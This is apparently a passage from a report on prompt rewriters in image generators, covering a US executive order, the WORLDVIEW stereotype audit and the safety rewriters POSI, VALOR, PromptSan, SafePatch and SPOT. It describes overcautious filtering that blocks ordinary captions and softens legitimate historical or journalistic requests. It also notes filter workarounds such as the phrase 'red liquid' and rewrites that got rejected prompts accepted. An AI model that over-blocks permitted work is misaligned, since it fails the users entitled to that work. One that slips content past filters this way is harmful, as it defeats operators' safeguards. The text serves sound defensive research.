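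President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The first example it gives is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope in its pictures. The order doesn't name Google, but the description matches the Gemini pictures.

The order's explanation of the cause is less accurate. It attributes the errors to a model "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google did tune Gemini to show varied people, but its account describes a failure to exclude historical cases, not a decision to put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order also says that "another" model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other groups, although Gemini's users had complained of similar refusals.

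The order sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must prioritize historical accuracy when users ask for facts, and their developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Disclosing the system prompt is one way for a vendor to meet the second condition. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

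Chinasa Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who was skeptical of the wider campaign, told Michigan Public (2025) that people often blame the model when a chatbot doesn't share their point of view. That may be true of many political complaints about chatbots, but it fits the complaints about Gemini's pictures poorly, since Google agreed that the pictures were wrong.

The order applies directly only to federal purchases, so it wouldn't stop a company from offering a consumer product like the Gemini app of 2024. It also covers only large language models, which it defines by their ability to produce "natural-language responses to user prompts". An image generator that produces only pictures falls outside that definition, and the order left the Office of Management and Budget to advise agencies on whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI. But a rewriter does produce text in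 response to a user's prompt, so the order may cover the rewriter in an image service sold to a federal agency.

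## Testing the rewriter for cultural stereotypes

Outsiders had to guess how Gemini was rewriting prompts in 2024 because they couldn't see the revised text. An auditor who can collect the revised prompts can test a rewriter much more directly. Urman and colleagues did this in 2026 with WORLDVIEW, a benchmark that tests what rewriters add when a prompt names a country. They released the prompts, the revised prompts and their code so others can repeat the audit.

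### Why pictures alone don't reveal the cause

If a user asks for a person doing sports in Egypt and gets a runner in front of the pyramids, either model may have added the pyramids. The generator may have added them because they are common in its training pictures of Egypt, or the rewriter may have added them to the prompt. The picture would look the same either way, but the fix depends on the source. An operator can change a rewriter's instructions in an afternoon, but usually has to retrain a generator to change what it tends to draw.

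Urman and colleagues sent DALL-E 3 this request in Arabic. The revised prompt described the person running along the Nile while "the historic pyramids loom in the background". The rewriter added the pyramids to the prompt, although the generator might have drawn them anyway.

Both the rewriter and the image model can contribute to stereotypes. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, had DALL-E 3 draw people from 208 countries cooking at home and playing soccer in a park. The original prompts never mentioned tradition, but 88% of the revised cooking prompts contained the word "traditional", and 53% of the cooking pictures showed traditional clothing. Only 4% of the revised soccer prompts contained the word, yet 27% of the soccer pictures showed traditional clothing. The rewriter probably contributed to the traditional clothing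 in the cooking pictures, but it can't explain most of the traditional clothing in the soccer pictures unless other words in the revised prompts had the same effect.

### The WORLDVIEW prompts

The benchmark starts with 280 everyday prompts in English, such as "a living room". There are 20 for each of 14 subjects, including housing, work, religion, politics and policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote them together to avoid assuming a Western setting.

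Each of the 280 prompts has a baseline version that names no place. For the other versions, the researchers translated the prompt and added a country or region, so "a living room" became the Italian for "a living room in Italy". Native speakers checked the translations. The benchmark has 15 languages and 31 pairings of a language with a country or region. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian. Including the baselines, there are 280 + (280 × 31) = 8,960 prompts.

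The researchers sent every prompt to three systems and tried up to five times when a system refused:

| System | Date | Revised prompts analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | January 2025 | 8,808 |
| Imagen 4 | March 2026 | 8,960 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, with GPT-5.4-nano as the rewriter | April 2026 | 8,855 |

The researchers could audit only systems that returned the revised prompt, which ruled out xAI's. They translated GPT-Image's non-English revised prompts into English before measuring anything.

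### Markedness: how far a country is from the default

A rewriter that assumes an American setting will write much the same text for "a living room" and "a living room in the United States". Linguists call such a default "unmarked", because nobody needs to point it out. Markedness measures how far the text moves when the prompt names a country:

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

Here e₀ is the embedding of the revised prompt without a country, and e₁ is the embedding of the revised prompt with one. A sentence encoder, a language model that embeds text as CLIP embeds pictures, produces both. The researchers averaged the scores over all the prompts for each pairing.

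This invented example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds. The baseline is (5, 0), the US version is (4, 3) and the Finnish version is (3, 4), so each has a length of 5.

- **US:** the cosine similarity is (5 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.8, so markedness is 0.2.
- **Finland:** the cosine similarity is (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.6, so markedness is 0.4.

In the real audit, the US was closest to the default in all three systems, with scores of 0.21 to 0.31. The UK came next at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Middle Eastern and North African countries scored almost as high.

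The ranking matters because it shows which country the rewriter uses as its default. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland should differ from one in Egypt.

Rewriters give different answers to the same prompt, so even two revisions of "a living room" would score above zero. Some of the US score may therefore be ordinary variation, but the researchers don't report how much variation there is. An auditor can run the baseline prompts twice and use the difference as a reference point. Language could also affect the scores, because the US and UK prompts were in English, like the baseline, while most of the others changed both language and country. It can't be the whole explanation, however, because German prompts about Germany scored lower than English prompts about Australia or India.

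### Flattening: the same few words everywhere

A high markedness score could come from varied, well-chosen detail. The second measure therefore looks for a narrow vocabulary that the rewriter repeats whatever the subject. An auditor calculates it in four steps:

1. **List the added words.** Keep the content words that appear in the revised prompt but not in the original. Remove place names such as "Cairo", because they reveal only that the rewriter mentioned Egypt.
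2. **Score each word.** The researchers used TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high for words that are common in one set of texts and rare in the others.
3. **Calculate prevalence.** This is the share of a pairing's different added words that score above a cutoff. The cutoff is the 75th percentile of all scores for that system.
4. **Calculate spread.** This is the share of the pairing's prompts to which the rewriter added at least one of its ten highest-scoring words.

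Flattening is the mean of the two shares:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose a rewriter adds 50 different words to ten prompts about one country. Ten of the words are distinctive, so prevalence is 10/50 = 0.2. Nine of the prompts contain a top-ten word, so spread is 0.9. Flattening is the average of the two, 0.55. For a second country, 20 of the 50 words are distinctive, but only three of the ten prompts contain a top-ten word. Prevalence is then 0.4, spread is 0.3, and flattening is 0.35. The rewriter adds more local vocabulary for the second country but uses it only where it fits.

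Urman and colleagues wanted the score to be high only when prevalence and spread are both high. An ordinary mean doesn't guarantee that, as the first country's score of 0.55 shows, so an auditor should report prevalence and spread separately.

Rewriting flattened Switzerland and the Nordic countries the most. Finland with Swedish prompts scored 0.55 in GPT-Image, and all three Swiss pairings scored above 0.48 in every system. Only 15 to 22% of the added vocabulary in these pairings was distinctive, but 77 to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of the top ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

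The two measures can give different results. Switzerland was only moderately marked, while some Arabic-speaking countries were heavily marked but only moderately flattened. The ranking of pairings by flattening stayed similar when the researchers changed the cutoff and the number of top words.

### Reading the words

The scores can't tell an auditor whether the repeated words are stereotypes, so the researchers also read the 20 most distinctive words for every pairing. These are some of DALL-E 3's:

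| Country | Distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Egypt | pyramid, sphinx, desert, papyrus |
| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, tacos |
| Saudi Arabia | desert, thobe (a long robe), palm, dune |
| Switzerland (German) | alps, chalet, snow, fondue |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, baseball |

Pyramids were the most distinctive addition to prompts about Egypt in all three systems. But every country has a list of distinctive additions, because any ranking puts some words at the top. The American list is as stereotyped as the others, although the rewriters used its words in fewer prompts.

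Full revised prompts are often more revealing than single words. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree. Australia's word list includes "opus", probably because the software reduced "opera" to its Latin singular. GPT-Image's list for mainland China includes "tidy", "locate" and "word", which look like leftovers from translation. These could raise a country's flattening score even if the rewriter added no stereotype.

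Urman and colleagues deliberately set no standard for correct representation. They argue that the people whose cultures appear in the pictures should help decide. Finland does have snow, and no formula can determine how many pictures of Finland should show it. An auditor could ask reviewers from each country whether an added detail suits the subject. Snow suits a Finnish ski trip, but a reviewer might question it in most pictures of Finnish advertising or politics.

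Rewriting can reduce stereotypes as well as introduce them. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) used it to lower their stereotype index by 61% for prompts about places and cultures and by 69% for prompts about occupations. But participants often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had expected. Those expectations are a weak defense of the Egyptian results, because the WORLDVIEW prompts about Egypt were in Arabic, and someone who asks in Arabic for a person doing sports in Egypt probably doesn't need the pyramids to recognize the country.

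### The causal test

To find out whether the rewriter's words actually change the pictures, the researchers needed generators that wouldn't rewrite the prompts again. They chose two open ones, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 Dev, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took the English prompts about the US, the UK, Australia and India, together with GPT-Image's revised versions.
2. They sent both versions of each prompt to both generators with the same settings.
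3. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, described every picture in detail.
4. They calculated markedness and flattening from the descriptions, and compared how often particular words appeared.

The same generator drew both pictures in each pair, so its own bias affected both. Any consistent difference between them must therefore come from the revised prompt.

Markedness rose for all four countries with FLUX and for three with SDXL. For India, SDXL's rise was too small to rule out chance. Flattening rose in every case:

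| Country | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised | FLUX, original | FLUX, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| UK | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| US | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Some of these scores are above 1, which is impossible for the mean of two shares. The researchers seem to have added prevalence and spread without dividing by two. That wouldn't change the percentage increases, but it means the scores aren't comparable with those for the revised prompts. The UK alone accounts for about half of SDXL's average increase and four-fifths of FLUX's.

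The individual words are easier to interpret. With FLUX, "union", from the Union Jack, appeared in 12% of descriptions of UK pictures made from original prompts and 40% of those made from revised prompts. "Rain" rose from 0% to 9% for the UK, and "desert" rose from 0% to 14% for Australia.

India is a partial exception. Even with the original prompts, the generators drew bindis and dhotis, and the descriptions mentioned curry. The rewriter added other markers, such as marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (decorative floor patterns). An operator who corrected only the rewriter would remove these additions but still get the bindis, dhotis and curry.

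This is good evidence that a rewriter can cause stereotyped pictures, but it comes mainly from four countries with English prompts and from one small rewriter. The countries whose depictions were most flattened weren't in the main test. A later test supports the main result for one more country, Switzerland, and separates the effect of language from that of rewriting. Changing only the prompt's language produced unrelated words such as "billboard" and "stovetop", while rewriting the English prompt produced "lederhosen" and "fondue".

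The test also compares whole prompts. A revised prompt is longer and more detailed than the original, so some of the change could come from detail that has nothing to do with culture. An auditor could isolate the effect of the cultural words by adding a third version, the revised prompt with those words deleted.

Another weakness is that a machine describes the pictures. The researchers checked 150 descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural details, but they call the check informal. Alsudais found that when prompts named a country, automatic scorers tended to rate pictures with traditional clothing as better matches, although the prompts hadn't asked for it. For the cooking pictures, GPT-4.1 mini gave an average of 85.3 out of 100 to those with traditional clothing and 76.4 to the rest. Without the country's name, the averages were 91.2 and 90.4. An auditor who used such a scorer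 to pick the "best" pictures would favor stereotypes, so people from the countries concerned should check at least a sample.

### Uneven refusals

DALL-E 3 refused political prompts much more often for some countries than for others:

| Prompts about | Political prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Mainland China, in Chinese | 72% |
| Taiwan, in Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 52% |
| Russia, in Russian | 50% |
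| English-speaking countries | Under 17% |

DALL-E 3 therefore refused many prompts for one country that it accepted for another. We can't tell from the refusal rates whether the rewriter or another layer, such as a filter, refused them. GPT-Image refused no more than 20% of the prompts on any subject, with no large differences between countries, and Imagen refused none.

Alsudais's prompts were about ordinary activities, not politics, but OpenAI's API still raised a safety flag whenever one named South Sudan, so he had to leave the country out of his study. He also couldn't get pictures for Sudan and Myanmar.

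Refusals also affect the other measurements, because a refused request returns no revised prompt. DALL-E 3's scores for China leave out many of the political prompts that its scores for the US include. An auditor should report refusals by country and subject, and compare countries only on prompts that succeeded for all of them.

### Repeating the audit

Auditors will have to test newer systems because providers are retiring older ones. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed DALL-E 3 from its API on May 12, 2026. OpenAI scheduled GPT-Image-1.5 to shut down on December 1, 2026, and GPT-5.4-nano on April 1, 2027. Google has also deprecated Imagen. The method still works wherever a system returns its revised prompts, and OpenAI's API reference still lists a field for them.

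The same method can test for gender stereotypes. The auditor would write prompts such as "a person cooking", "a woman cooking" and "a man cooking" for many everyday activities, with "a person" as the baseline. If the revised prompts for men are consistently closer to the baseline than those for women, the rewriter treats men as the default. If words such as "elegant" and "smiling" appear for women whether they are cooking, voting or repairing a car, flattening will be high. For occupations, the auditor could compare "a person drinking coffee" with "a nurse drinking coffee" and "an engineer drinking coffee". A nurse's uniform would be a reasonable addition, but the auditor should look for gendered words.

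If a rewriter deliberately inserts gender and ethnicity, the baseline will contain randomly chosen identities. The auditor should count the words for these identities separately and remove them before calculating either measure.

Urman and colleagues only compared each rewriter's inputs with its outputs. An auditor with access to the model can also look inside it for the cause of stereotypes. When Park and colleagues removed the language models' system prompts, the embeddings of job prompts became less strongly associated with gender. The demographic details in the models' decoded text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, so checking the text can't replace checking the pictures.

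They also found that stating one attribute in a prompt can change others. The prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair. A gender audit should therefore score only the attributes the prompt leaves open, including ethnicity and age.

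## Rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones

A safety rewriter can remove nudity, violence or hate from a request, as well as famous names. Developers still want this. *Boogu-Image-0.1*, for example, lists "occasionally unsafe" prompts among the reasons its models need a rewriter. An operator first has to decide when to rewrite such a request and when to refuse it.

### Refusing or substituting

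Suppose three people ask an image generator for a photo of the same well-known senator in handcuffs. A lecturer wants an example for a class on fake pictures, a joker wants to amuse friends and hasn't thought about where the picture might end up, and a propagandist wants to fool voters. The system can refuse, or it can draw an unnamed politician instead without telling them.

| User | Case for refusing | Case for substituting |
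|---|---|---|
| Lecturer (means no harm) | The user knows at once to look for an example elsewhere | An unnamed politician may be good enough for the class |
| Joker (careless) | The user learns that real people are off limits | The joke may survive, and the picture can't damage the senator |
| Propagandist (hostile) | The user gets nothing, and the operator has a clear record of the attempt | The user gets no usable fake and no hint about which words caused the problem |

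Replacing a harmful request with a harmless one works best when the user is joking. It is less useful against propagandists than it seems, because anyone can see that the image shows the wrong face and reword the prompt.

However, the operator can't choose a response by motive, since all three prompts are the same. A more practical test is whether the request would still be useful without the forbidden part. A party invitation with LeBron James as a jockey still works, more or less, with another basketball player. But a convincing fake certificate has no harmless version, and in an example from OpenAI, its launched system refused a request for a Missouri birth certificate in an invented name.

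When the detector is poor, refusing also does more damage than rewriting. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) ran two published prompt filters on 3,000 ordinary photo captions, and they blocked 13.5% and 32.9% of the captions. A rewriter with an equally poor detector would still have returned a picture each time.

### OpenAI's substitutes for famous names

OpenAI's substitutes differ in how much they reveal about the person they replace. "A political leader", which replaced Kim Jong-un, could be almost anyone, so it prevents a fake picture of Kim but loses the joke about a dictator on holiday. The description that replaced Nelson Mandela's name keeps more of the user's idea, so it may still produce Mandela's face. With the early version, even "a famous pop-star" sometimes produced an image of a real pop star.

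In the early trial, which included more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images, or less than 2.6%, showed public figures. OpenAI then tested the system on 500 prompts that GPT-4 had written to request public figures. They appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and none of the launch version's. But OpenAI had added other safeguards at the same time, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of replacing names either.

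OpenAI's published and leaked rules on artists' styles differ. The system card describes a refusal when a user asks for the style of a living artist, while under the leaked instructions, ChatGPT was supposed to replace the artist's name. A user who named a living painter might have received either response.

### The Universal Prompt Optimizer

*Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced POSI, an early safety rewriter that needs no access to the generator's internals. The researchers began with I2P, a collection of 4,703 real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They asked GPT-3.5 to write harmless versions of 3,561 of these prompts. It refused some, which left 3,390 pairs. They then fine-tuned LLaMA, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on these pairs.

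They then used reinforcement learning, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 drawing the pictures. The reward was

R = 5(1 − q) + min(0.31, c) − penalty

Here q is the image classifier Q16's confidence that the picture is inappropriate, and c is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the revised prompt. The penalty keeps the rewriter close to its fine-tuned version.

This reward strongly favors safety. Lowering q from 0.6 to 0.4 adds one point, while a good match between text and picture adds at most 0.31. Because c measures the picture's match with the revised prompt, not the user's, a rewriter that ignored the request could still score well on it. Only the penalty discourages the rewriter from drifting.

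The researchers tested POSI on 300 I2P prompts held out of training, generating ten pictures for each. Q16 and NudeNet, a nudity detector, classified 49% of the pictures from the original prompts as inappropriate. Fine-tuning alone reduced this to 38%, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 24%. Because Q16 had also supplied the reward for training, the researchers checked the results with a separate judge. It flagged fewer pictures overall, but the share still fell by about half, from 25% to 13%.

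POSI also lowered the rate for Stable Diffusion 2.0, from 45% to 25%. When the team combined POSI with generators that already had safety guidance, the match between the pictures and the original prompts fell by 12% on average. The team didn't measure image quality.

In a smaller test, POSI rewrote 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney had rejected. DALL-E 3 then accepted 18 of the rewritten versions, and Midjourney accepted 19. These results are a success only if the new pictures are harmless, because a rewriter could also get a forbidden request past a filter while keeping most of its content.

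### VALOR: detect first, then rewrite

POSI has no separate step for deciding whether a prompt needs changing. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, put that decision first. Their system, VALOR, checks each prompt in four ways:

- **Words:** it looks for exact matches with a list of more than 150 blocked words and phrases.
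- **Meaning:** it compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe phrases, and flags a cosine similarity above 0.32.
- **Values:** it flags prompts that are close to both a sensitive place and an inappropriate act. Pole dancing at a party may pass, but not in a session of Congress.
- **Intention:** it analyzes the grammar to find a prohibition of something unsafe, as in "naked running is forbidden". An image generator may ignore the last word and draw the runner.

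A prompt that raises no flag goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise a language model rewrites it, with instructions that depend on the problem:

| Problem | Instructions to the rewriter |
|---|---|
| Unsafe content | Remove sex, violence, hate and self-harm, avoid words such as "blood" and "zombie", and use respectful language or artistic metaphors |
| Values | Keep the creative idea, but change the setting or the behavior |
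| Intention | Describe a prohibition sign with bold text and a crossed-out symbol, not the forbidden act |

The intention instructions take priority over the others. The revised prompt replaces the original only if it passes another safety check, which should also confirm that it keeps the user's intent. The paper's pseudocode omits this check, and the text doesn't explain what happens to a rejected rewrite. Refusing the request would be a safe default. VALOR can also inspect the finished picture and redraw it as an illustration.

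The instructions for unsafe content include "underage" material among the things to remove. If a sexual request involves a child, the operator should refuse the request instead of rewriting it, and keep the original prompt for review, because a rewrite would serve the user and could hide the attempt.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 32.1% to 7.3% on I2P's sexual prompts, and from 16.8% to 0.4% on 500 prompts from the forum 4chan. Another table in the paper shows no unsafe pictures for the same sexual prompts, and the paper does not explain the difference. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model as the rewriter, the rate fell from 27.8% to 5.3%.

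To measure the effect on harmless requests, the team used captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The match between text and picture didn't change. FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, improved slightly from 17.04 to 15.89 (lower is better). This gain is probably noise, since a safety rewriter has no obvious way to improve pictures of everyday scenes.

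Detection matters more for harmless requests than for harmful ones. On a set of 412 prompts about behavior in sensitive places, the full system wrongly flagged 6.5% of the acceptable prompts and missed 11.2% of the unacceptable ones. A version that rewrote everything missed no unacceptable prompts but altered every acceptable one. VALOR added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt, a noticeable delay given that Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 1.8 seconds to generate an image.

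### One harmless request, step by step

A park manager wants a picture of a sign and types "naked running is forbidden", one of Zhao and colleagues' example prompts. The rewrites and similarity scores below are invented. The paper doesn't specify the acceptance check, so the check here is to run the detectors again and see whether the sign still states the rule.

The intention check flags the prompt, so the rewriter receives the instructions for prohibition signs. Its first attempt is "A white sign with a crossed-out running figure and the words 'No naked running' in bold." Its second is "A white sign with a running figure in shorts and a T-shirt, and the words 'Runners must wear clothes' in bold."

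| Check | Original prompt | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked words | "naked" | "naked" | None |
| Similarity to unsafe phrases (limit 0.32) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Inappropriate act in a sensitive place | No | No | No |
| Rule still stated | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Rewrite | Reject | Accept |

The first rewrite described a harmless sign, but the word list wrongly rejected it for quoting the rule. If the system had treated the request as ordinary unsafe content, the rewriter might have returned a prompt for a clothed runner in a park. That prompt would pass every safety check but be useless to the manager, so the acceptance check has to cover meaning as well as safety.

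### PromptSan: changing the numbers behind the words

*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptSan, a system that changes the numbers representing the prompt inside the generator instead of using a language model to write a new prompt. Both of its versions leave a prompt alone unless a text classifier flags it.

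PromptSan-Modify calculates how much a small change to each token's embedding would change the classifier's output, and selects the most influential 10% of tokens. It then adjusts only those tokens' embeddings, in ten small steps, so that the classifier labels the prompt harmless. Adjusting every token worked less well.

PromptSan-Suffix adds 20 learned tokens to the end of the prompt. The tokens start as random numbers. In training, the system attaches them to harmful prompts, generates images, and uses an image classifier to find the ten tokens that matter most for safety. It then adjusts those ten using the text classifier and repeats the process. PromptSan-Suffix has separately trained suffixes for different kinds of harm, such as nudity and violence.

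They tested both versions on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4. NudeNet found 659 exposed body parts in the pictures made without protection, 43 in those made with PromptSan-Modify and 38 in those made with the suffix version. These figures count body parts, including feet and armpits, so they don't give the share of unsafe pictures. The team showed only a few example pictures for other harms, such as violence.

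On COCO captions, PromptSan scored about as well as other safety methods on image quality and on how closely images matched the text. But Xie and colleagues give no score for the unprotected generator, so it is unclear how much, if at all, PromptSan degrades images for harmless requests.

Combining the two versions made the results worse. Modifying the prompt and then adding the suffix left 47 body parts. Adding the suffix first left 201, perhaps because it misled the classifier meant to find the harmful words. Operators who combine safety measures should test them together, even if each works well alone.

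PromptSan also produces no readable revised prompt for an auditor to inspect.

### Safe rewrites as training data

A rewriter can also help to train a safer generator. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, use one to prepare examples for SafePatch, a safety module that runs beside the generator:

1. A language model receives an unsafe prompt, a definition of unsafe content and a set of small tasks to complete in order.
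2. It writes several safe versions, changing only the phrases that break the rules. It then scores each one for safety and for closeness to the user's intent, and the system keeps the best.
3. The generator draws several pictures from that version. Automatic detectors remove unsafe pictures, and a vision-language model removes those that have lost harmless details. Human reviewers check the rest against the original prompt.
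4. The surviving pictures, paired with the unsafe prompts, teach SafePatch to steer the generator toward the safe picture.

The same language model writes and grades the prompts, so it may overlook its own mistakes. The human reviewers are therefore important, although they make the method harder to scale. After training, users' prompts reach the generator unchanged.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafePatch reduced the rate of unsafe images on I2P from 27% to 7%. On COCO captions, text match and image quality stayed almost the same (CLIP went from 31.28 to 31.46, and FID from 25.22 to 24.90). Generation is slower and needs more computation with the extra module, but Meng and colleagues don't say how much.

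### Which results are comparable

The papers' figures can't be used to rank these systems, because even their baselines differ. For the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P prompts, Wu and colleagues reported 49% unsafe pictures, while Meng and colleagues reported 27%. Both teams used Q16 and NudeNet, but Wu's team counted exposed bellies and armpits as inappropriate and used only a sample of the prompts.

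VALOR's evaluation used the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, which seems to detect little besides nudity. When Meng and colleagues used that checker as an output filter, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 23% to 8% for sexual prompts, but only from 32% to 28% for violent ones. VALOR's score of 99.3% safe pictures for violent prompts is therefore weak evidence that those pictures were safe.

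Lee and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They tested several systems with the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the same judges, again Q16 and NudeNet. CoProV2 and Unsafe Diffusion are two other sets of harmful prompts. The last three columns concern harmless COCO captions:

| System | Unsafe, CoProV2 | Unsafe, I2P | Unsafe, Unsafe Diffusion | Text match (CLIP, higher is better) | Quality (FID, lower is better) | Prompts left unchanged |
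|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 36% | 52% | 33.42 | 32.34 | All |
| POSI | 16% | 15% | 19% | 28.49 | 34.26 | 25.9% |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% | 33.28 | 32.61 | 92.4% |
| A learned addition to the prompt | 7% | 12% | 11% | 27.70 | 46.39 | Not reported |
| SPOT | 4% | 6% | 4% | 33.36 | 32.46 | 97.7% |

POSI and VALOR prevented about the same amount of harm, but POSI did far more damage to harmless requests because it rewrote three-quarters of them. POSI's I2P score may overstate its safety, since its developers had trained it on most of those prompts. The learned addition, which resembles PromptSan's suffix, was safer than either but had the worst scores on harmless captions. Lee and colleagues tested neither PromptSan nor SafePatch.

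SPOT is their own system, and its low rates come partly from a check of the finished picture. Its text stage is still useful to an operator, because it chooses among several rewrites by an explicit rule. For each candidate it calculates

J = d + α × max(0, u − τ)

where d is the distance in meaning from the user's prompt, u is a language model's estimate of the risk, τ is the risk the operator accepts, and α sets how heavily to punish any excess. The lowest J wins.

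In a hypothetical example, τ is 0.05 and α is 20. The original prompt has d = 0 and u = 0.60, so J is 11. A light edit with d = 0.4 and u = 0.04 has a J of 0.4, and a complete rewrite with d = 1.1 and u = 0.01 has a J of 1.1. SPOT picks the light edit. The complete rewrite is safer, but once u is below τ, reducing it further doesn't lower J.

Lee and colleagues also prove a minimum for how often the system must change what the generator draws to meet a safety target, which is zero if the prompt already meets it. If a prompt produces unsafe pictures 40% of the time and the operator will accept 5%, the system has to change the picture in at least 35% of cases.

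All these tests used open generators that are much weaker than today's commercial ones. The difference between rewriting everything and rewriting selectively should carry over to newer systems, but the percentages may not.

### How rewriting fails

A rewriter can remove forbidden words but keep the idea behind them. VALOR's instructions ban "blood" and recommend artistic metaphors, so the model could write "red liquid", a phrase OpenAI's testers used to get around filters. Toxicity scores may miss this because they measure wording, and mild wording can still describe a bloody scene. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) had several models rephrase unsafe prompts and used toxicity scores to test whether the added detail made them worse. The scores suggested it didn't, averaging only 0.117 out of 1 for one model, Janus Pro.

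Some prompts produce explicit images even though their wording is harmless. Meng and colleagues used 50 prompts that combine a country's name with the word "body", which reliably lead generators to draw nudity. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asked for the actress Jennifer Lawrence in the style of the painting *Bathing the Red Horse*, and the picture was too explicit to print without blurring. A text-only rewriter has to predict what the generator will draw from such a prompt. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, by Jeon, Oh and colleagues, therefore uses a vision-language model that checks the generated images before revising the prompt.

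A rewriter can also wrongly alter harmless requests, especially on medical and historical subjects. VALOR's blocked words include "baby", "pills", "knife" and "breasts", so a request for a midwife's poster or a leaflet on breast cancer would trigger a rewrite. Zhao and colleagues tested 452 prompts with sensitive vocabulary, including health warnings and Holocaust education, and the false positive rate stayed below 1% with Llama as the rewriter. They wrote those prompts themselves, so an operator should repeat the test with real requests from doctors and teachers.

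Broad instructions make this failure more likely. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite prompts to avoid a list of content that includes "suffering", "blood" and "weapons". A history teacher couldn't get a realistic picture of a 1916 field hospital under that rule. The model that judged the pictures was given the same list, so it would have counted a cheerful, bloodless hospital as a success.

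SPOT's instructions go further, requiring a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene" suitable for very young children, even at the expense of the original atmosphere. In one test, the researchers requested xenophobic graffiti on a wall in a multicultural neighborhood, scrambling the wording to imitate an attack. SPOT returned "a vibrant mural celebrating diversity and unity". That is a good response if the user is a vandal looking for ideas, but it gives a journalist writing about racist vandalism the opposite of what they asked for.

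The journalist would at least notice the change, but other users may not. Someone who asks for a scene of a famine or massacre they know little about could receive a softened version and assume it is accurate. Even a user who sees that something is wrong may pay for several more attempts, each of which the rewriter changes in the same way.

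## Comparing rewriting with output filtering

An output filter examines the finished picture, so it doesn't have to predict what the generator will draw, as a text-only rewriter does. But by then the operator has already paid to generate it. Many operators use both and need to know how much protection each one adds.

### What the words and the picture reveal

Harmless words can produce a prohibited image, and OpenAI concluded from visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood, that it needed several layers of protection. Such images can also appear when nobody intends harm. An early version of DALL-E 3 occasionally drew suggestive images, most noticeably of women, from innocent prompts such as one about a person enjoying a picnic with snacks on a checkered blanket. A text check would find nothing wrong with that prompt, and a rewriter could easily have written it.

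A picture can also look harmless when the request isn't. If a user asks for a smiling middle-aged man "for a fake dating profile", the result is an ordinary portrait, and only the prompt reveals the purpose. A rewriter might remove that phrase because it doesn't describe anything visible. An output filter should therefore receive the user's original prompt along with the picture.

| | Rewriter | Output filter |
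|---|---|---|
| Works from | The prompt, and sometimes the conversation | The picture, and sometimes the prompt |
| Cost | A language model call before drawing | A finished picture, plus the check |
| Likely to miss | Harmless words that lead to a forbidden picture | A harmful purpose, or a small detail |
| Effect of a false positive | The user gets a different picture | The user gets no picture, or waits for another |

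### The test on 500 public-figure prompts

OpenAI's test on public figures produced the best-known result for a system that combines rewriting with output filtering. To check the pictures, OpenAI used a classifier to find faces and GPT-4 to identify them, and then people reviewed the answers.

| Outcome | Share | Prompts out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% | 169 |
| The image component refused | 29.0% | 145 |
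| A picture showing a public figure | About 0.7% | 3 or 4 |
| A picture without one | About 36.5% | About 182 |

The whole system's failure rate is low, at 0.7%, but failures make up nearly 2% of the pictures that users would have received.

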